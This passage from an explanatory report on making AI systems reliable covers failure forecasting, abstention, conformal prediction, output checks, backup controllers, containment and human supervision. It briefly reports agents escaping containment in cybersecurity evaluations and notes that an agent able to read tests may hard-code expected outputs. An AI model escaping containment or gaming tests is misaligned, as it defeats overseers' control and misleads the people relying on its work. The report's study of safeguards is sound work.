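The method has several limits. It assumes that the test queries and later ones come from the same source, so it doesn't account for changes in how people use the model. The researchers didn't study adversaries who adjust their queries in response to the model's answers. Someone has to define a behaviour before measuring it, so the forecast doesn't cover kinds of failure nobody has thought of. If one exact phrase triggers a failure while similar phrases are harmless, the ten highest scores may show no sign of it.

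The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and Butler and Finelli warn against this kind of extrapolation. Even so, the method can warn a developer after a test in which nothing went wrong, which the rule of three can't do. A forecast of high risk is more useful than a forecast of low risk, because the developer can act on it even if it is off by a factor of ten.

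### Testing where failures are likely

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim about an AI system needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration in service. A change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches can invalidate that evidence, so they recommend retesting whatever the change affects. If a system updates itself from experience, they would treat every update it keeps as a new version.

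They recommend monitoring systems in use and recording both how much work a system has done and how often it has failed, because a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of incidents alone. Failures also tend to cluster, and the analysis has to allow for this. When they analyzed how often test drivers and driverless cars in California left autonomous mode, Waymo's record seemed to improve slightly, but the improvement was indistinguishable from chance once they allowed for clustering.

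For tests before release, Pan and colleagues suggest concentrating on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, such as broken tools or misleading documents. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if testers know where the failures are. Suppose all of a system's failures occur when a tool breaks, which happens on 1% of tasks. If the system passes 3,000 tests with a broken tool, its failure rate in those conditions is below one in 1,000, so its overall rate is below one in 100,000. Showing the same with tasks drawn at random from ordinary use would take 300,000 tests.

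Predictable failures therefore take fewer tests to rule out and are easier to guard against. This advantage disappears if the system also fails on tasks where every tool works, because 3,000 tests with broken tools don't measure how often it fails on the other 99% of its work. Testing agents can also cause harm. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

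## Ways to make failures more predictable

A builder who can't predict a component's failures, or easily test for them, can still change how it fails. This doesn't make the component better at its job, and sometimes it makes the component do less. For example, the fail-fast modules in Tandem's computers stop when they detect a fault, which is useful only where stopping does no harm.

### Safe states

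A safe state is one in which a system does no harm and can stay for as long as necessary. On many railways, a weak current runs through the rails of each section of track and holds a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the position that allows a green signal. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire also cuts off the current and turns the signal red. In older mechanical signals, gravity returned the arm to the stop position if the control wire snapped. Similarly, a spring pushes a lift's brake closed, and an electromagnet holds it open only while the power is on.

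The engineers didn't need a list of everything that could go wrong, because any fault that removes the power has the same outcome. But harmless faults also stop the service, so trains run late and elevator passengers get stuck between floors.

The remaining failures supply power when there should be none. Railway engineers call these wrong-side failures. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left from rewiring work fed current to a relay while a train stood on the track. The signal behind the train failed to turn red, another train ran into it, and 35 people died.

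An aircraft in flight has no safe state. It is safe only once it has landed, and landing requires working controls, so designers have to keep some control available after a failure. For the same reason, shutting down both of Ariane 5's navigation units was the wrong response. A driverless car is an intermediate case because it can stop, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

### Answering only some cases

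For a system that answers questions, the closest thing to a safe state is to decline and pass the case on, usually to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction, and they describe it with two numbers. Coverage, $c$, is the share of cases that the system answers, which is not the same as the detection coverage of a check. Selective risk, $r$, is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the system scores its confidence in each answer and withholds those that don't meet a threshold.

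Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give a formula for the effect. If the system leaves its answers unchanged and only withholds some of them, it simplifies to

$$r = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,g}{c}$$

where $r_0$ is the error rate when the system answers everything, and $g$ is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Suppose a pricing program gets 200 of 1,000 difficult orders wrong. The firm lets it answer 80% of them and hands the other 200 to a clerk:

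| Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Errors among the 800 answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (withheld at random) | 160 | 20% |
| 40% | 120 | 15% |
| 60% | 80 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The clerk does the same amount of work in every row, so the whole gain across rows comes from the discrimination of the confidence scores, which the Princeton researchers found to be weak in many agents. In the first row, errors still fall from 200 to 160 because the program answers fewer orders. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can seem to improve this way without making any better decisions, so they compare methods only at the same coverage.

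The firm also has to choose the threshold. If the clerk costs $5 an order and a wrong price costs $40, the program should answer whenever its chance of error is below $5/40$, or 12.5%. If a wrong price costs $100,000, the limit is 1 in 20,000. The firm can't set the threshold from a ranking alone, because it needs to know what error rate each score corresponds to. By the rule of three, it would need about 60,000 correct answers in a row above the threshold to show that their error rate was below 1 in 20,000.

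How much a score helps depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a small model, on a set of science questions. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its error rate was 36.9% using the average likelihood of the words in the answer as the score, and 27.1% using the model's check of its own answer. With a 10% limit on errors, it could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first score and 46.3% using the second. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different likelihood score reduced it to 37.5%. A firm should therefore test a score on its own cases before relying on it.

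Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues compared this with external filters, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered factual questions. One filter sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings differed. About 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, almost the same share as for a leading training method. The training method's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. A firm can also adjust the share of questions the filter lets the model answer at any time, whereas the trained model's share hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards. But because the filter looks for disagreement between answers, it will miss an error that the model makes every time.

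Standard tests have encouraged models to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guesses. "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a right answer instead earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

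Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

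Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested whether current models abstain in the right places. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct option with a wrong one and asked again. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Abstains when the right option is present | Abstains when it is missing |
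|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Astra abstained far more than Sol, but only 54% of its abstentions came when the right option was missing, and abstaining at random would have given 50%. That figure somewhat understates Astra's performance, because the benchmark counts an abstention as a mistake whenever the right option is present, even if the model couldn't identify it. The published figures imply that when the right option was present and Astra chose an answer, it was right about 92% of the time, against 58% for Sol. When no option was right, Astra still picked one 26% of the time. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

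### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a system's uncertainty a statistical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a range or a set of answers that will contain the truth in, for example, 90% of cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version. If the mail-order firm has a program that forecasts delivery times, the method works as follows:

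1. Set aside 99 past deliveries that the program has not learned from.
2. For each one, calculate how many days the forecast missed by.
3. Sort the misses and take the 90th smallest, say two days.
4. For each new parcel, promise the forecast plus or minus two days.

If the new parcel comes from the same source as the other 99, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. With $n$ past cases and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the firm uses the miss ranked $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. This works even if the program predicts badly, but the ranges will then be too wide to be useful.

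The guarantee covers the average over all cases. In Barber and colleagues' medical example, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

The same gap appears if a system answers only when it is sure. Suppose that on 500 multiple-choice questions the method returns a single option, which is right 80% of the time, and on another 500 it returns several options that always include the right one. Overall, the sets contain the right option 90% of the time, as promised. But if the system answers the first 500 and hands over the rest, 20% of its answers will be wrong.

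A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. No two patients have exactly the same combination of age, history and symptoms, so past data can't rule out that a new patient's outcome will be quite different from those of similar patients. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that a method with such a guarantee and no such assumptions must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every such combination. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also derives limits of this kind.

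A weaker guarantee is nearly as hard to meet. To guarantee 95% for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, a method can do essentially no better than aim for 99.5% overall, because if all the errors fell on one group containing a tenth of patients, a 0.5% overall error rate would mean a 5% error rate for that group. Naming a few large groups in advance is more practical, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes procedures for this. The doctor could calibrate separately for patients under 25, but would need data from enough past patients of that age.

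The guarantee also lapses if the system changes after calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%. They varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the stored model, which operators often change to suit users or save memory. For one setting, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the researchers had calibrated under that same setting. When they had calibrated under a different one, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The model and the questions were the same, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. Calibrating under every permitted setting and using the most cautious threshold restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger.

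### Checking the output

Sometimes it is much easier to check an answer than to produce one. A builder can then let an untrusted component produce the answers and check them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify.

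The fast program runs first, and a small verified program lets it move items around but not add, remove or alter any. When it finishes, the small program goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always right, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person replaced the fast program. The check adds a small delay, and the occasional run is slow.

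Both parts of the guard are necessary. If the fast program could delete items, it could return an empty list, which would pass any test of order.

If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a small program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones under the permitted rules, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. But somebody has to write the theorem in that language, and if they write the wrong theorem, the program will still accept a correct proof of it.

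Other checks test only part of what makes a result correct. A type checker rejects a program that tries to add a price to a customer's name, but accepts one that adds the delivery charge twice. Reconciling a firm's records with its bank statement exposes a payment that appears in only one of them, but not a payment that went to the wrong supplier and appears in both.

Much work has no quick check. Checking a medical diagnosis or a summary of a long contract may require repeating most of the work. Programmers often rely instead on a test suite, a set of example inputs with the outputs they expect. If none of the examples includes a customer with two discounts, a pricing program that fails to apply the second discount will pass.

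An incomplete test suite becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. Suppose an AI agent writes programs until one passes the tests, and 5% of its attempts are wrong but pass. On an easy job, where 60% of attempts are right, about one in 13 accepted programs is wrong. On a hard job, where only 1% of attempts are right, five in six accepted programs are wrong. An agent that can read the tests may do even worse, by writing a program that returns the expected outputs.

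Written checklists have similar gaps. For one benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis and the legal software company Harvey check every document against its sources as well as a list of criteria. A document that meets every criterion but contains a significant fabrication gets no credit.

### Simple backup controllers

Sha points out that it may be possible to tell whether an aircraft could recover after carrying out a steering command from a complex flight program, even when it is impossible to tell whether the command is the right one. His Simplex architecture uses this to run a complex controller that nobody has verified alongside a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller when necessary.

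The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state that will follow. If that state is inside the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

Suppose a car's simple controller does nothing but brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the car is recoverable if the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle satisfies

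$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the monitor checks twice a second. If the complex controller holds the car's speed, in half a second the car will be 40 metres away and need 40 metres to stop, which is just enough, so the monitor allows it. If the complex controller accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, the car will be 39.75 metres away and need 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the brakes come on.

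If the brakes perform as modelled, the car will not hit the obstacle, however badly the complex controller behaves, but it may still drive to the wrong town. If a wet road halves the brakes' effect, a car that starts braking 40 metres away will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

A monitor that switches too early wastes much of what the complex controller can do. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* describes a more precise switching rule and tests it on an inverted pendulum, a standard control problem that resembles balancing a pole upright. The rule made the usable region 227% larger than an earlier method had, and the system remained safe.

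A simple secondary controller gives an aircraft a partial substitute for a safe state. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle. The two controllers differ, like the programs in N-version programming, but *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on an earlier paper by Sha, summarises Sha's view that a simple and reliable core matters more for safety than the degree of diversity.

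### Limiting how wrong a value can be

A cruder guard rejects values outside a plausible range. If the goods in an order cost the firm $40 and their list price is $50, the firm can reject any total below $40 or above $50. The pricing program may still be wrong, but its error can't cost the firm more than $10 on that order.

Prata, Rela and colleagues, in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, call a system "fail-bounded" if its output is always either correct, wrong by no more than a known amount, or absent. That is a weaker promise than fail-fast and a much stronger one than none. They tested it on a program that multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The check adds a row of column totals to the first matrix before multiplying:

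$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \\ \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{6} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \\ \mathbf{62} & \mathbf{72} \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of the result should still contain the column totals, and it does, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The full method does the same with the rows of the second matrix. Computers round their results, so the check must allow a small tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that.

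The researchers ran the program thousands of times and flipped one bit in the computer's hardware at random during each run:

| Version | Faults injected | Wrong results outside the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,809 | 25.9% |
| Standard check | 8,645 | 1.8% |
| Protected check | 9,768 | 0% |

The standard check adds only 0.3% to the running time for matrices with 1,000 rows. It missed some faults because they corrupted the data before the check began or after it ended, and others because they made the program skip the check. The protected version therefore runs the check twice. Each successful check supplies part of a code number, and whoever reads the result can reject it if the number is wrong. A separate checksum protects the data on the way in and out.

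Bounds work well in systems that correct themselves. A furnace controller measures the temperature continually, so it can compensate for one slightly wrong command as it would for a draught. Prata and colleagues protected a commercial furnace controller with bounds, which added about 14% to its running time. After injecting almost 50,000 faults, they estimated with 99% confidence that less than 0.009% escaped the protection. Bounds work less well when small errors accumulate. A pricing program that undercharges by $1 on every order stays within its bounds but loses $10,000 over 10,000 orders.

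### Containing the harm

Most of these guards require somebody to describe a wrong output or a dangerous state. Containment can limit the harm from failures that nobody foresaw, because it requires only a list of what the firm must not lose.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. To transfer money, a bank's computer must take it from one account and add it to another. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the database uses its log to restore the original balances. Transactions require some extra writing, and other users may have to wait. A transaction doesn't help if the transfer goes through with the wrong amount.

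To correct an error found after a change is complete, a firm needs a way to undo the change, usually by keeping old versions of its data. This works only if somebody notices the error before the old versions expire or other work comes to depend on it. Restoring last week's stock figures is easy, but it won't return the goods that the warehouse ordered because of the incorrect ones.

Spending limits cap how much a failure can lose before someone notices it. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect in Paul and Nandy's incidents, so an AI agent limited to $500 a day can lose about $2,100 in that time. The limit has to cover everything that can fail together, since 20 agents with the same fault and a separate limit each could lose $42,000. It must also apply to the total, not just to each payment, because a $50 cap on each refund still allows a $500,000 loss if the agent can issue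 10,000 of them.

Hospitals have to contain human errors in the same way. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, for example by disabling the button for some minutes after each dose.

Narrow permissions remove categories of harm. An agent that drafts replies to customers needs to read their orders, but doesn't need to change prices or delete records. However, the agent will sometimes lack a permission it needs, and the job will have to wait. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private records and send email can leak the records.

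Most of these measures don't work for irreversible actions. A firm can undo only what it controls, so it can't take back a sent email, a published secret or an injected drug. A refund doesn't give a customer back a missed holiday. A money limit doesn't help if a single disclosure does all the damage.

Firms can still make some irreversible actions less final. An email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a program can mark files for deletion a month before it erases them. A program can also leave the irreversible step until last, after every check has passed, and a person can approve it first. Each of these measures slows the work, and a delay is useful only if a person or an automated check is likely to catch the error in that time.

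### When the guard fails

A guard is also a component, so it can fail, and people can rely on it too much. Both happen in practice. At Clapham Junction the protection itself failed, some of the faults Prata and colleagues studied bypassed the check, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's guarantee stopped holding when somebody changed a setting.

Relying on a safeguard can cancel its benefit. Suppose a program gets 1% of orders wrong and a clerk catches 95% of the errors, so 5 in 10,000 orders go out wrong. The firm then adds an automatic check that catches 90% of errors before the clerk sees them. The clerk now sees errors so rarely that she catches only 40% of those that remain, and 6 in 10,000 orders go out wrong, slightly more than before the check was added.

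A guard can be far simpler than the component it protects, so it doesn't always need a guard of its own. The program that checks whether a list is in order is short enough to verify completely, so Sha can rely on it without trusting the fast sorting program. He requires the simple part of such a system to be safe from corruption by faults in the complex part, to run in time, and to work correctly despite every fault its designers have assumed.

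The objection is much more serious when a guard is as complicated as the system it guards. A language model that reviews another model's work meets none of Sha's conditions by default, and the two may make the same errors. Confidence scores are also weak guards, because they usually depend on the model whose errors they are supposed to reveal.

A firm can measure how well such a guard works by planting errors and counting how many it catches, as Prata and colleagues did with hardware faults. The test has to cover the clerk as well as the check, and the firm should repeat it after every change to the model or its settings. Planted errors may also help keep the clerk attentive by giving her something to find.

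## When a system can run without a person watching

A system runs unattended when no person watches it continuously or approves each action. In the mail-order firm, the clerk is the last check against a bad invoice and the most expensive one. Whether the firm can do without her depends on how often the system fails, what a failure costs and how many failures she would catch.

### What a check is worth

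Suppose an action fails with probability $q$ and each failure loses $L$. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of failures before they do harm. On average it saves $qdL$ per action, so it pays if

$$qdL > c$$

Suppose an AI agent that pays suppliers gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, and each wrong payment costs the firm $100,000. Checking a payment costs $5, and the check catches 70% of wrong payments. Checking saves an average of $0.0001 \times 0.7 \times 100{,}000 = 7$ dollars per payment, which is more than $5, so the firm should check every payment.

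If all the failures occur in a known 1% of payments, such as those to new suppliers, the firm can check only those and prevent the same losses for an average of 5 cents per payment. If a failure costs only $1,000 and could occur in any payment, a check saves 7 cents on average but still costs $5, so the firm should run the agent unattended and absorb the losses.

This table gives the average cost per payment, including the failures that slip past the check:

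| Loss per failure | No checks | Check everything | Check a known 1% that contains every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $3.05 |
| $1,000 | $0.10 | $5.03 | $0.08 |

In the top row, checking everything is only $2 better than checking nothing. That advantage disappears if the clerk catches fewer than half the failures. It also disappears if she wrongly blocks one good payment in 100 and each mistake costs $200 to fix.

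A system that isn't worth checking may not be worth running either. If the agent saves $6 of work per payment, the firm loses money in the top row unless it knows which 1% of payments to check.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton reliability study, that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. By the formula, with the same $5 check, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can run unchecked if a failure costs less than about $7,000. At 99.999%, the limit is about $700,000. An agent that orders stationery could therefore run unchecked at a much lower accuracy, but 99.999% would be far too low for one that could damage a power station.

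Rabanser and colleagues don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach such levels. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

### Is predictable failure better than rarer unpredictable failure?

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the same researchers and two colleagues write that a system with known, expected failures is "often preferable" to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They present this as a lesson from nuclear risk assessment.

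We can test the claim by comparing two payment agents. Agent P fails once in 10,000 payments, always within a known 1% of them. Agent U fails half as often, but at random and without warning. A check again costs $5 and catches 70% of failures. The firm can also have the clerk make the known 1% of payments herself instead of P, for $5 each. For the table, we assume that she makes no mistakes and that the firm runs U in whichever way is cheaper.

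| Loss per failure | P, with checks on the known 1% | P, with the known 1% given to the clerk | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.05 (no checks) |
| $100,000 | $3.05 | $0.05 | $5.00 (no checks) |
| $10 million | $300.05 | $0.05 | $155.00 (checks on everything) |

U is at least as good as P when a failure costs $1,000, but P is better at $100,000, as the Princeton researchers would expect.

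When a failure costs $10 million, P is better only if the firm can avoid the risky payments altogether. If it only checks them, 30% of P's failures still get through, and U is cheaper because it fails less often. Knowing where to look also saves the firm very little, because a $5 check is so cheap compared with a failure that the firm would check every payment anyway. At very high stakes, predictability is therefore mostly useful to someone who has another way of doing the dangerous part of the work.

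U is also the better choice if it fails rarely enough. With a loss of $100,000 per failure, an unchecked U beats P with checks if it fails on fewer than about 1 in 33,000 payments. To beat P with the clerk, it would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 2 million.

These averages can hide the risk of a disaster. Suppose U makes a million payments a day, one in 10,000 fails, and each failure costs the firm $1,000. If the failures are independent, the firm loses about $100,000 a day, rarely much more or less, and can budget for it. Now suppose instead that every payment fails on one day in 10,000 and none fails on the other days. The average loss is the same, but about once in 27 years the firm loses a billion dollars in a day.

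Preferring predictable failure can therefore be wrong when losses are small, have a known limit and occur independently, or when the alternative fails much less often. If an agent can pay any sum to anyone and runs as thousands of identical copies, its losses have no known limit and many copies can fail together, so its average failure rate is a poor reason to let it run without a person watching.

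### Why people miss rare failures

The formula treats the catch rate $d$ as fixed. For a human supervisor it probably isn't, because people are worse at finding rare events.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who supervise chemical plants and aircraft have trouble monitoring them. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a machine that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

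She pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then expects the operator to judge whether it is working properly. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

An operator who does notice a failure then has to take over. Skills fade without practice, and it takes time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over without warning has no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

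She advised leaving the watching to automatic alarms and, where stopping is simple and cheap, shutting the process down automatically. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where a process can fail within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

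Bainbridge argued from other people's studies. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on the same problem. Twenty-four adults steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest.

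For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed the same throughout, at 87.5% for some and 56.25% for others. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After the first 40 minutes, people whose computer's reliability varied caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven.

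In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. They also found that people with no other task detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied, so divided attention seems to matter as much as boredom. But even the better computer failed twice every ten minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would watch for a failure that happens once a month.

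The constant computer had a predictable failure rate, but the participants had no way of knowing which malfunctions it would miss, so they could get used to it without learning which ones to watch for. This result is therefore not evidence against predictable systems.

### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

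Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff challenged the usual explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed, no correction key | Targets missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
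| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without the key, the results closely matched those of Wolfe and colleagues. With it, the remaining rise in misses was too small to distinguish from chance. Many misses were apparently slips by people who had got into a rhythm of answering "absent" and realised a moment too late that they had seen a tool. A short delay before each approval takes effect might therefore prevent some errors by a supervisor who approves hundreds of actions a day. The experiment was small, though, with ten people in each group and only 20 targets per person in the rarest condition.

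*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could still distinguish them from other objects about as well as before, but needed much more evidence before answering "present". This shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, perhaps because almost all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

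The exact size of the shift is uncertain. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may be a sign of publication bias, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. But they expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

The evidence about professionals is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even in novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a study of radiologists that found no significant effect. They point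 out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while people in their own experiment spent less than three.

Targets can be much rarer than one in 100. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so failure to recognise them may explain some of the difference.

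If clerks who check payments behaved like these players, they would catch only 27% of failures when checking every payment. Each check would then save an average of $2.70, less than the $5 it costs. Checking only the known 1% would still be well worth it, because one in 100 of those payments fails and the clerks would probably catch most of the failures. Knowing where failures occur may therefore make each check more effective as well as reducing the number of checks. The exact figures are not reliable for payments, since they come from a task using X-ray pictures of bags.

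It is hard to make people better at spotting rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

The probe-trial study found that planting known targets among the real cases reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target it planted. A firm that plants errors to keep its clerk attentive should therefore vary them, or she may get better at finding only the planted kind. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Bainbridge warned against the cruder approach of making the computer itself fail more often, because the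 operator would stop trusting it.

### When people overrule an AI system

A supervisor who suspects an error still has to decide whether to overrule the system. Bansal and colleagues studied this decision with a game about an assembly line. An AI system advised workers on whether each object was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that found the right answer but earned them nothing.

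If $p$ is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its answer raises the expected score only if $4p > 16(1-p)$, or $p > 0.8$. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn a high score only by learning where Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds. Across the experiments, workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features than when it failed on two such combinations. They generally scored lower when the objects had more features.

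Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed workers who tried but never found the pattern. The game also revealed every mistake immediately. A supervisor of a system that fails silently doesn't get that feedback, and may never learn even a simple pattern.

People can make a system's results worse by overruling it too often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. They chose correctly between following and overriding the advice in 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following it.

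Supervision worked much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI systems. The teams got 81.7% of answers right. People alone got just over a third right, and even perfectly picking the best AI on each team would have given only about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses. Choosing between two answers may be easier than deciding whether a single answer is wrong, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

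It is still unclear which patterns of AI failure people handle best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared them. The existing results suggest that before a firm counts its supervisors as a safeguard, it should measure what they change and whether those changes are improvements.

### Driverless metros

Trains have run without drivers for decades. The metro in the French city of Lille opened in 1983 with no staff on board, and by 2018 the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro lines.

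Engineers made this possible mostly by simplifying the railway. The trains follow a fixed track with no other traffic. Fences or tunnels keep people away, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is there. Automatic signalling keeps the trains apart. If something goes wrong, a train can usually stop safely. Staff in a control room supervise the whole line and respond to alarms, so nobody has to watch the track continuously.

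These measures keep the conditions of use almost the same every day, so past performance is a good guide to future performance. They are expensive, and a city can't put platform doors along every street.

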